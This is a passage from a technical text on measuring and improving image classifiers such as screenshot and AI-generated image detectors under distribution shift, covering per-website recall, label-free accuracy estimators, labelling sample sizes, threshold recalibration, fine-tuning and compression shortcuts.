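### One average for several websites

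The recall of 93.5% is also an average over screenshots of five websites, and more than half of the screenshots show Twitter. The table compares two classifiers on a test set with the same mix. One is equally good on every site, while the other finds every screenshot of Twitter, 4chan and Reddit but misses all those of Facebook and Instagram.

| Website shown | Test screenshots | Found, equally good everywhere | Found, blind to two sites |
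|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2,920 | 2,730 | 2,920 |
| 4chan | 2,025 | 1,893 | 2,025 |
| Reddit | 436 | 408 | 436 |
| Facebook | 283 | 265 | 0 |
| Instagram | 99 | 93 | 0 |
| All | 5,763 | 5,389 (93.5%) | 5,381 (93.4%) |

The two classifiers have nearly the same recall. In a collection where half the screenshots show Twitter and half show Instagram, the first would still find about 94% of them and the second only 50%. There is no reason to think the 2018 classifier missed every screenshot from any one site, but its published recall doesn't rule this out.

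Weighting every website equally would reveal the second classifier's failure, because its average recall would fall to 60%. With more websites, even an equally weighted average can hide a failure. If recall is 95% on nine sites and 45% on a tenth, the average is still 90%.

A classifier trained on the hardware photographs in *E-Waste-Bench* was right on 64.3% of the test images overall, but on only 42.1% of those from marketplaces and auctions. Lobandi and colleagues consider these images the closest match to the used equipment that such a classifier would have to sort.

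Measuring a separate score for each website requires enough test images from each. A random fifth of the 2018 dataset would contain about 99 Instagram screenshots. If the classifier found 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The score would apply only to Instagram screenshots collected in the same way.

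## Estimating accuracy on the collected screenshots

A user with 10,000 screenshots can estimate a classifier's accuracy from its outputs alone, or pay people to label a few hundred images and check its predictions against those labels. Using only the outputs costs almost nothing, but every method for doing so relies on an assumption about how the screenshots differ from the source dataset, and the user usually can't check that assumption.

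### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the screenshots, so an average confidence of 0.86 gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. This assumes that confidence matches accuracy on the new collection, which it often doesn't.

The difference of confidences allows for a classifier that was already over-confident on its source dataset:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

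This assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same size.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts uncertain predictions instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out source images.
2. Choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of source images below it equals that error rate.
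3. Count the target images below the same cutoff. Their share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 held-out source images, with a mean confidence of 0.92. On the 1,000 screenshots from the earlier calibration example, it labels 708 correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.862.

| Confidence | Mean within the band | Source images | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
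| Below 0.7 | 0.62 | 100 | 240 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.82 | 100 | 160 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.97 | 800 | 600 |

Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 86.2%, and the difference of confidences gives 90 − (92 − 86.2) = 84.2%. ATC uses a cutoff of 0.7 because 10% of the source images have a confidence below it, which matches the source error rate of 10%. Of the screenshots, 24% fall below the cutoff, so the estimated accuracy is 76%. The true accuracy is 70.8%.

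The 100 source images below the cutoff may not be the same images as the 100 mistakes. For example, 45 of the mistakes might lie below the cutoff and 55 above it. ATC would still estimate the source error correctly, because the 55 correct predictions below the cutoff would offset the 55 wrong ones above it. Its estimate of the target error is correct only if these two counts are also equal on the target data. On the screenshots, the wrong predictions above the cutoff outnumber the correct ones below it by 52, so ATC undercounts the mistakes by 52.

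Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with actual accuracy on many shifted datasets, after temperature scaling on source images. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points.

| Target images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, new photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
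| Digits from other datasets, including house numbers | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, familiar varieties | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| 26 classes of objects, varieties absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

ATC gave the most accurate estimates in every row, but its estimates were off by 20 points on unfamiliar varieties of object. Screenshots with new layouts and subjects may resemble that case more than a second batch of ImageNet photographs.

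### Estimates from agreement between models

Two copies of a network, trained the same way but with different random seeds, will disagree on some images. According to *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), the share of new images on which they disagree nearly equals their error rate. If they disagree on 12% of a collection, each should be wrong on about 12% of it. The rule worked well on images like those used in training. When Garg and colleagues tried it on images that differed from the training data, its estimates were off by 6.2 percentage points on the ImageNet classes and by 24.4 on the digits.

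Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, explain why. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 80% of trained copies answer "real" and 20% answer "generated". Two random copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of these images are real, a random copy is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. But if only 30% are real, the copies are right 38% of the time and still agree 68% of the time. The rule therefore depends on the copies' votes being calibrated on the target collection, and checking this requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration got worse as the copies disagreed more, which makes the rule less reliable in the cases where users most need it.

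In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared how often pairs of neural networks agree on the source data with how often they agree on the target data. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to both agreement rates and accuracies, the agreement rates usually lie on nearly the same straight line as the accuracies described earlier. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a user can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, a classifier with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3), or about 77%.

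The agreement rates also provide a check on the method, because if they don't lie close to a line, the accuracies probably don't either. The table shows how closely the agreement rates followed a line and the average error of the better of two versions of the method.

| Target images | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
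| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

This version needs at least three classifiers. A user with only one can save copies of it at different stages of training and compare those. On ImageNetV2, accuracy estimates made this way were off by an average of 3.6 points. Someone who uses a commercial detector can't use either method.

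### How a format shortcut defeats the estimates

In the earlier two-feature example, the detector of AI-generated images with weights (0, 2) relies on file format alone. It classifies every source image correctly, always with a confidence of 0.88. If all the screenshots in a collection are compressed and half of them show generated pictures, the detector labels every screenshot "real" with the same confidence, so its accuracy is 50%.

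Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 88%. The difference of confidences gives 100%, because confidence hasn't changed. ATC also gives 100%, because no source image was wrong and no screenshot has lower confidence than the source images. A second detector with the same shortcut would agree on every screenshot, so the estimated error rate from disagreement would be zero.

The estimates are more accurate when the classifier relies only partly on the shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved that ATC is accurate for a simple classifier with one content feature and one shortcut if the only change is how often the shortcut points to the wrong class.

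Suppose the content feature always points to the right class, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 4. The format cue has a strength of 1 and points to the wrong class for 10% of source images. The classifier is wrong when a misleading cue outweighs the content, which happens for a quarter of the misleading images, so the source error is 2.5%. ATC sets its cutoff at an absolute score of 0.5. The quarter of misleading images with a content strength between 0.5 and 1.5 fall below this cutoff, and no other images do. If the cue misleads for 60% of screenshots, 15% of the predictions are wrong and 15% fall below the cutoff, so ATC's estimate is exact.

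Compression often also weakens the content traces. If their strength never exceeds 1, the classifier misclassifies all of the misleading 60%, but only half of those fall below the cutoff. ATC then estimates an accuracy of 70% when the true accuracy is 40%. Garg and colleagues found a similar overestimate when they narrowed the range of the content feature in simulations.

### Why no label-free method works for every collection

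Suppose two collections contain exactly the same 1,000 images of posts, but every post in the first is genuine, while someone made 300 of the images in the second with a tool like TweetGen. A classifier that labels everything "genuine" is 100% accurate on the first collection and 70% accurate on the second. Any method that uses only source data and unlabelled images must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 15 points on one of them.

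Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be calculated from labelled source data and unlabelled target images only if the assumptions about the shift leave one possibility for p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. If two possibilities remain, one can always construct a classifier that follows the first wherever they differ. Its accuracy depends on which possibility is true, which can't be determined from these data.

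Even two standard assumptions can give different accuracy estimates for the same data. Suppose a phishing detector responds to one visible cue, such as a login form. Half of the source pages are phishing pages, and the detector flags 90% of those and 30% of the genuine ones, so it is right 80% of the time. On a new collection, it flags 36% of the pages.

- Under label shift, only the class proportions have changed. The base rate must be 10%, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.
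- Under covariate shift, a page with the cue is as likely to be phishing as before. That makes 75% of flagged pages and 87.5% of the others correct, so the accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the error caused by a wrong assumption about what has changed, using customer records instead of images. Their classifier predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They tested it after making the customers less active, after a simulated fault that replaced half of the activity records with zeros, and after both changes together. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to source records that resemble the new ones, assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, assumes that only the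 recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both kinds of change were present, it was better to assume that nothing had changed. Screenshots usually combine both, with new subjects and altered files. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the known faults on labelled data. For screenshots, a user could display labelled source images in a web page, capture them, send the captures through the same platforms and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. This would show the effect of file handling but not of unfamiliar content.

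### Newer methods and tests on web images

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) considers both how confident a classifier's predictions are and how evenly they are spread over the classes. Its best measure is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per image and one column per class. With two classes, the scaled norm is 1 if the classifier is certain of every answer and splits the images evenly, 0.71 if it is certain that they all belong to one class, and 0.5 if it gives every image a probability of one half. The format-only detector, which labelled every screenshot "real", would therefore get a suspiciously low value.

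On damaged versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of birds, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC. To convert the norm into an estimate of accuracy, the user has to fit a line to other labelled collections, such as damaged copies of the source images. The norm also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than about 0.4 times as common as the most common one. In a collection with 7.4% screenshots, that ratio is 0.08, and even a perfect, fully confident classifier would have a nuclear norm of only 0.87.

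*ALSA*, by Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), estimates accuracy from a classifier's raw scores for all classes. It uses labelled source images to learn which regions of score space tend to contain correct predictions, then averages the estimated chance of a correct answer over the target images. For images far from any region it has learned, it assumes chance-level accuracy. On Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from three different sources, its estimates were off by 7.8 points on average, compared with 41.6 for ATC. On ImageNetV2, ATC did better, with an error of 0.8 points against 3.2. ALSA's estimate would also be wrong for the format-only detector, because that detector's scores for the screenshots are the same as for real source photographs.

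*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes FRAP, a method that compares the classifier with a second model, either CLIP or the similar network SigLIP, neither of which was trained on the task. FRAP adjusts the second model's temperature until its probabilities are as close as possible to the classifier's, then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scores each prediction by how well it matches this average and applies a cutoff chosen on source images, as ATC does.

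With CLIP as the second model, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points over 18 groups of test sets, slightly better than the best earlier method's 6.7, and it had the lowest error in only six of the groups. With SigLIP and a fixed temperature, the error was 5.7 points. Replacing the second model's probabilities with random ones raised the error to only 8.1 points, so much of the performance comes from the rest of the procedure. FRAP assumes covariate shift, and it needs a second model that can recognise the classes and doesn't share the classifier's shortcut. CLIP can probably recognise a chat screenshot, but without training it may not reliably tell a real photograph from a generated one.

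A method's published error is also a poor guide to its error elsewhere. ATC's accuracy estimates for new collections of CIFAR-10 images were off by about 3 points in the tests by Garg and colleagues but by 12 in the FRAP study. The FRAP study included classifiers saved at different stages of training, which may explain much of the difference.

None of these studies tested screenshots. The closest available test is an older benchmark of web images, *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023). It contains 143 sets of pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, collected from search engines and photo sites such as Google, Baidu and Flickr through searches by colour and searches for cartoons, plus 37 sets of generated images. For one network, the label-free methods had an average error of 3.6 points on artificially damaged images, 5.3 points on the ordinary search results and 9.1 points on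 the cartoons.

Those errors would probably be larger on a real collection. Sun and colleagues converted each method's output into an accuracy by fitting a line to the other 179 sets, which were all labelled, and hardly any users have labelled sets like these. They also removed unsuitable images by hand and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels, which would make most of the text in a screenshot unreadable.

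### How many screenshots to label

Labelling a random sample of the collection needs no assumption about the shift. If a classifier's accuracy is p and a user labels n random images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / margin²

At an accuracy of 80%, a margin of 5 points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 labels, and a margin of 3 points takes about 683. Someone with no idea of the accuracy can plan for the worst case, an accuracy of 50%, which takes 385 labels for a margin of 5 points. The size of the collection hardly matters unless it is small. At 80% accuracy, a margin of 5 points takes 240 labels for a collection of 10,000 screenshots and 198 labels for a collection of 1,000.

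Measuring recall takes far more labels when positives are rare. At a base rate of 7.4%, 246 random images contain about 18 positives. If the classifier finds 15 of them, its estimated recall is 83%, with a 95% interval from roughly 61% to 94%. This is the Wilson interval, which suits small samples; the simpler formula above would put the upper end at just over 100%. A margin of 5 points would take about 214 positives, which means labelling about 2,900 randomly sampled images.

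### Sampling by predicted class and by website

A user can get more from the same number of labels by dividing the collection into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. To estimate overall accuracy, the user then weights each group by its share of the collection:

accuracy = W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + …

where W is a group's share and a is the accuracy in its sample.

In the calculation for a collection with 7.4% screenshots, the 2018 screenshot classifier flagged 2,111 of 10,000 images, and about a third of those were screenshots. If a user labels 123 flagged images and 123 unflagged ones, and the classifier is right on 40 and 122 of them, the raw accuracy is 162 out of 246, or 66%. This is far too low because half the sample is flagged, compared with 21% of the collection. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives 0.211 × 0.325 + 0.789 × 0.992 = 85%, with a margin of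 error of about 2 points. A simple random sample of 246 images would have a margin of about 4.5 points.

Recall is still hard to measure this way. The 123 unflagged images in the sample stand for 7,889 in the collection, so each missed screenshot in the sample represents about 64. With one miss, the estimated recall is 91%, and with two it is 84%. The user can get a more precise estimate by dividing the unflagged images further by score and labeling more of those just below the threshold, where most missed screenshots probably lie.

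The same approach works for websites. Suppose a collection has 9,000 screenshots of Twitter and 1,000 of Instagram. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 from Instagram, too few to estimate accuracy on that site well. If the user instead labels 100 from each site and the classifier is right on 92 of the Twitter screenshots and 60 of the Instagram ones, the weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 89%. The Instagram figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, small enough to show that the classifier does much worse there. If no record says which site an image shows, a program can assign images to sites. Wrong assignments make the groups less useful but don't bias the overall estimate, as long as every image belongs to exactly one group before sampling starts.

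### Reposted screenshots

Popular screenshots turn up many times in a collection, and their copies can strongly affect the measured accuracy. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 images are copies of one post, and the classifier is wrong on all of them but right on 90% of the rest. Its accuracy is 72% per image and about 90% per distinct post. The per-image figure shows how much of the collection is labeled correctly, while the per-post figure better estimates accuracy on posts that haven't appeared yet.

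A random sample gives a valid margin of error for the exact collection even if it contains copies. For predicting accuracy on future screenshots, though, ten copies of a post are worth little more than one. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of copies of each post in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between copies in whether the classifier is right. ρ is 1 if the classifier is always right on all copies of a post or wrong on all of them. With three copies of each post and a correlation of 0.8, 246 labels give about as much information as 95 independent labels, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows from 5 to 8 percentage points.

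Perceptual hashes can find most of these groups. A person then needs to label each post only once, provided the label doesn't depend on anything that differs between the copies. The classifier should still process every copy, because differences in compression can change its output.

### When labellers are wrong or disagree

More labels reduce random error, but they don't correct mistakes that labellers keep making. If a two-class classifier is right on 90% of images, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the label errors are independent of the classifier's errors, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%.

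Even rare labelling mistakes badly distort measured recall when the positive class is small. At a base rate of 7.4%, 1,000 images include 74 screenshots and 926 other images. If labellers wrongly mark 2% of the 926 as screenshots, about 19 images will be mislabelled. The 2018 classifier would flag about 69 of the 74 real screenshots but only 3 of the 19 mislabelled images, so its measured recall would drop from 93.5% to 78%.

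Having two people label each image independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, shows how unreliable the labels are. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, 9% of the labels in a sample changed when the team's leader rechecked them. Two experts using Borenstein and colleagues' 20 categories of misinformation images chose exactly the same set of categories for only 37% of images. If people disagree because they read the definition differently, settling the definition is better than taking a majority vote.

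Dropping the images that people can't agree on makes the remaining sample easier, much as choosing clearer ImageNet photographs raised accuracy by 14 points. It is fairer to report a range, from the accuracy with every disputed image counted as wrong to the accuracy with every one counted as correct.

### A vision-language model as labeller

A vision-language model can label the whole collection for much less than people would charge, but testing a classifier against those labels treats the model's mistakes as correct. On the climate images, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite has a precision of 71% and a recall of 88%. A perfect screenshot classifier judged against its labels would therefore appear to have a precision of 88% and a recall of only 71%.

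The estimated accuracy can also be too high. If the classifier and the labelling model make the same mistakes, perhaps because both use CLIP features, those mistakes count as correct answers. This probably happened with the near-copies in *E-Waste-Bench*.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's many labels with a few human ones. Let g be 1 if the classifier agrees with the model's label for an image and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if it agrees with a person's label. The estimate is

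accuracy = (mean of g over the whole collection) + (mean of c − g over the human-labelled sample)

The second term measures the bias caused by errors in the model's labels and corrects for it. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on a task with two classes, and the model's labels are right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the classifier's. The classifier agrees with the model on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the images. In a random sample with human labels, the average of c − g should be about 0.06, and adding this to 0.74 brings the estimate back to about 80%.

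The gain in precision depends on how good the model's labels are. The margin of error is about

1.96 √(var(g)/N + var(c − g)/n)

where N is the size of the collection and n the number of human labels. With N = 10,000 and n = 246, it is about 4 points in this example, compared with 5 from the human labels alone. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would be 2.9 points, about what 700 human labels would give without the model.

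The method also works with the classifier's own confidence as g, but this may barely reduce the number of labels needed. In the example of 1,000 screenshots, var(c − g) would be 0.201, compared with 0.207 for c alone, so the method would need about 3% fewer labels. The reduction is small because the confidence was only weakly related to which predictions were right.

If the model shares the classifier's mistakes, the correction still removes the bias on average, but the margin of error grows. It removes the bias only if the human-labelled images are a random sample or are weighted to make up for uneven sampling. If the images were chosen because users reported them or a moderator found them interesting, the correction could be misleading.

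## Which changes to training and use improve transfer

Users can improve a classifier with the same labelled screenshots they use to measure its accuracy, as long as they keep some aside for a final test. The easiest change is to set a new threshold. Retraining takes more work, but it may be the only option if the classifier's scores no longer separate the classes.

### Resetting the threshold

Suppose a detector of AI-generated images has a threshold of 0, and a user labels eight images from each of two collections.

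| Collection | Scores of generated images | Scores of real images | Correct at 0 | Correct at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.6, −0.9, −1.4 | −1.8, −2.2, −2.6, −3.1 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| B | 0.3, −0.7, −1.5, −2.4 | −0.4, −1.1, −1.9, −2.8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In collection A, all the scores are too low, and a threshold of −1.6 corrects every mistake. In collection B, the scores of the two classes overlap. Lowering the threshold there wrongly flags a real image for each extra generated image it catches, so no threshold classifies more than five images correctly.

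Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, reset the thresholds of nine detectors, usually with 100 labelled images from the target dataset. This raised the accuracy of one detector, RINE, from 81.8% to 97.9% on GenImage. On Chameleon, a set of generated images that people had mistaken for photographs, RINE's accuracy rose only from 58.5% to 58.8%, because its scores for real and generated images overlapped heavily.

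Resetting the threshold also recovered about half of the accuracy that AIDE lost to compression. Its average accuracy across 16 test sets fell from 92.8% on the original files to 65.9% at JPEG quality 95, and the new threshold raised it to 79.4%.

The gains persisted with as few as ten labelled images, but the test conditions were easy. Each test set had equal numbers of real and generated images, the generated images all came from one source, and the researchers appear to have set a separate threshold for each set. In a mixed collection, a single threshold has to work for images from every source. If only 7.4% of the collection is positive, labelling 100 images at random will yield about seven positives, too few to place that threshold precisely.

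If only the class proportions have changed, a user who knows the new base rate can calculate the threshold without labelling anything:

t = ln(π_s / (1 − π_s)) − ln(π_t / (1 − π_t))

Here π_s and π_t are the base rates in the source dataset and the target collection. For the 2018 screenshot classifier, moving from 73% screenshots to 7.4% gives 0.99 + 2.53, or about 3.5, so the classifier should flag an image only if its original probability is above 0.97. This threshold maximises accuracy if the classifier was well calibrated on the source dataset and each class looks the same in the target collection, but screenshots often don't meet the second condition.

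### Fine-tuning on the target collection

When the scores overlap, the classifier needs different features or different weights. Chandra and colleagues had little success with fine-tuning on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where UFD ended at 63%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) repeated the attempt with the same training and test images. Like UFD, their detector put a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network, but it reached 81%.

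Much of the difference came from the training settings. The table shows how accurately two networks, pretrained in the same way as CLIP, classified 116 images set aside for choosing between settings. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights.

| Learning rate | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| 0.0001 | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| 0.00001 | 83.8% | 84.6% |

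Always answering "fake" would be right on about 61% of the collection, so the networks had learned almost nothing at the highest rate. Someone who tried only that rate might conclude that pretrained networks can't handle images from social media. The same 1,161 images were enough to retrain the larger networks, although Chandra and colleagues had suspected that the collection was too small.

Tuning is only part of the explanation. Castaneda and colleagues retrained all the weights of their networks, whereas UFD's original design trains only the last layer. The open detectors also did badly before any fine-tuning, and Castaneda and colleagues' result doesn't change that.

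The 81% is close to the 82% that Chandra and colleagues report in their main text for the best commercial detector, though their supplement lists another at 86%. With 789 test images, the margin of error is nearly 3 points. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on next year's posts or another website.

The number of labels needed for fine-tuning depends on the task. Castaneda and colleagues trained on about 1,045 images after setting aside the 116. In the *FBHM* study, 500 memes were enough for a large improvement. Fine-tuning needs so few labels because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. Without pretraining, ConvNeXt never got above 66%.

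#### The risk of fitting one website

Suppose a user labels 1,000 screenshots for fine-tuning, 500 of generated pictures and 500 of real photographs. 450 of the generated pictures come from X, and 450 of the real photographs come from Facebook. A classifier that recognised only the two interfaces would be right on about 90% of a random test split, but it would label every image in a collection of X posts as generated.

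Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*. They trained a classifier on real images of cats and generated images of dogs, and its performance dropped sharply when they tested it on real dogs and generated cats. The best protection is to collect both classes from every website in similar proportions and to reserve all images from at least one website for testing.

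Training images also go out of date as new generators appear. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, which keeps retraining it on newly generated images. An older version had an AUC of 0.842 on images from generators missing from its training data, and a newer version had an AUC of 0.902 on those images. Calibration still got much worse under heavy recompression, so a user would need to check the threshold even after retraining.

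### Broad pretraining with frozen features

Another approach is to freeze a large pretrained network and train only the final layer. In the formula z = w · f(x) + b, the features f(x) stay fixed and training sets only w and b. With 1,000 features, that is 1,001 numbers instead of hundreds of millions. Training can't create a new feature for a quirk of the source dataset, but it can still put a large weight on an existing feature that responds to file format.

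*Simplicity Prevails* tests such linear classifiers on several recent networks. The researchers trained the classifiers on photographs and Stable Diffusion images from GenImage, without adding compressed or altered copies. They then tested them on the RRDataset images that Li and colleagues had shared through social apps or re-digitized from prints and screens. Each cell gives recall on generated images, then the false positive rate on real ones, both in per cent.

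| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After re-digitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP2, linear classifier | 94 / 22 | 71 / 7 | 72 / 21 |
| DINOv3, linear classifier | 93 / 5 | 71 / 2 | 65 / 4 |
| Perception Encoder, linear classifier | 95 / 8 | 69 / 1 | 55 / 9 |
| DDA | 90 / 6 | 53 / 7 | 30 / 4 |
| SAFE | 79 / 13 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 7 / 7 |
| NPR | 75 / 4 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 8 / 5 |

MetaCLIP2's figure of about 72% is its recall on generated images, not its accuracy on both classes. DINOv3 is arguably the better detector because it catches nearly as many generated images with far fewer false positives.

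#### Why the newer networks do better

The researchers think the newer networks do well because their pretraining data, gathered from the web, already contained many AI-generated images. They used each network's own features to compare images with a list of words. For generated images, the closest match was "AI generated" in MetaCLIP2 and Perception Encoder, but words like "portrait" in the original CLIP from 2021. A version of DINOv3 pretrained only on satellite images detected 12% of the generated images in Chameleon, compared with 90% for the version pretrained on web images.

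A rival explanation is that the newer networks have better features for all kinds of pictures. The satellite comparison can't rule this out, because satellite images lack faces, rooms and animals as well as AI-generated pictures. The results for SigLIP 2 also don't fit the researchers' explanation well. They say it relies on a dataset from 2022, before generated images became common, and it didn't match generated images with "AI generated". Yet its linear classifier averaged 82% on four collections of web images, compared with 61% for the first SigLIP. MetaCLIP, from 2023, did match generated images with "AI generated" but averaged only 65%.

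Some test images may also have been in the pretraining data, in which case the results would overstate how well the classifiers work on new images. To guard against this, the researchers collected 3,000 Midjourney images from late 2025, but they report only the word comparison for these, not the classifiers' accuracy. They acknowledge that they haven't shown what causes the improvement, since that would require pretraining the networks again on controlled data.

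#### When further training narrows a network

The same study found that adjusting the pretrained networks could make them worse. The researchers used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable corrections to a network's weights, and trained on images from a single generator. Perception Encoder's accuracy on Chameleon fell from 95.9% to as low as 63.5%.

By contrast, Castaneda and colleagues found that frozen networks did worse than fully retrained ones. The most likely reason is that they trained on images from the target collection. Further training fits a network more closely to its training images, which helps if those images resemble the target collection and hurts if they come from one old generator. The networks also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

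A classifier can still be far from reliable after broad pretraining. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, most of them from news stories, fact-checks and social media posts, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. They fine-tuned two versions of the broadly pretrained Perception Encoder on three other datasets. On eight existing test sets, the two versions averaged 92% and 95% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images). On the new collection, they scored 56% and 61% and detected only 21% and 23% of the fakes.

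All ten image detectors in that study also had an AUC 7 to 45 points lower than on the older test sets, so resetting the threshold would recover only part of the loss. Some of the fakes are photographs with one small change, such as two parked vehicles removed. In *Simplicity Prevails*, the linear classifiers caught only about half of such local edits, probably because these classifiers summarise the whole image, most of which is genuine.

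### Matching the processing

To address the format shortcut, developers need to change how they prepare the training images. If the developer of the detector with a content feature and a format feature compresses every training image, the format feature becomes −1 for both classes. It then can't help separate them, but training may still leave a weight on it. For example, if the format weight starts at 3 and the constant b at 0, each adjustment changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions, and both end at 1.5.

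On compressed images, the two cancel out, so the content feature, with a weight of 2, decides the class. On an uncompressed screenshot, the format feature is 1, so the two add 3 to the score. A screenshot of a real photograph scores −2 + 3 = 1, and the detector flags it.

If the developer instead compresses a random half of each class, the only solution that gives every generated image a score of 2 and every real one a score of −2 has a format weight of 0. Compressing every image the same way also removes the shortcut, but varying the compression independently of the class trains the detector to handle different formats as well. This fits the result from Grommelt and colleagues, who found that recompressing GenImage uniformly helped a lot on images compressed to a similar quality and much less on heavily compressed ones.

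*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on compressed and blurred copies of images makes detectors considerably more robust. But it notes that no set of alterations can cover every path an image takes through social networks, and that platforms don't disclose how they process images. Developers can at least create screenshots for training by displaying labelled images in a browser or app, capturing them and uploading the captures. They should put real and AI-generated images through the same steps.

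#### Resizing and cropping

Shrinking an image can erase the fine traces left by an image generator, so many detectors work on crops at the original resolution. Cropping is harder with a tall screenshot, because a crop of 224 by 224 pixels covers 1.7% of a phone screenshot of 1,170 by 2,532 pixels and might show only text.

Covering the whole screenshot takes at least 72 crops. Suppose the detector flags a screenshot whenever any crop looks generated, and each crop of a real image has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If these errors were independent, the detector would flag about half of real screenshots (1 − 0.99⁷² = 0.52). The true share would be lower because neighbouring crops tend to get similar scores, but developers still have to set the threshold to suit the number of crops. Whichever method they choose, they should use it in training, testing and deployment.

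Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, varied the training data, the pretrained network, the cropping method and the alterations applied to images during training. Good choices of these raised AUC under real-world conditions by an average of 26.87% across four types of detector, though more training data or larger-scale pretraining didn't always help. The 10,000 test images came from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X but excluded memes, screenshots and images with a lot of text, so the gain may not carry over to screenshots.

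### Cropping out the interface and reading the text

Cropping a screenshot to the photograph inside it lets the photograph fill the classifier's whole input and removes the buttons and text that the source dataset lacked. Without cropping, a photograph that takes up 780 of the 2,532 rows in a phone screenshot is only 69 pixels tall after the screenshot is resized to 224 by 224.

Yu and colleagues collected 126 fake images inside posts or collages and ran each detector on both the file as found and a crop of the picture.

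| Model | Type | Recall, whole file | Recall, cropped picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Image detector | 12% | 35% |
| CO-SPY | Image detector | 28% | 37% |
| DRCT | Image detector | 33% | 32% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Vision-language model | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Vision-language model | 62% | 34% |

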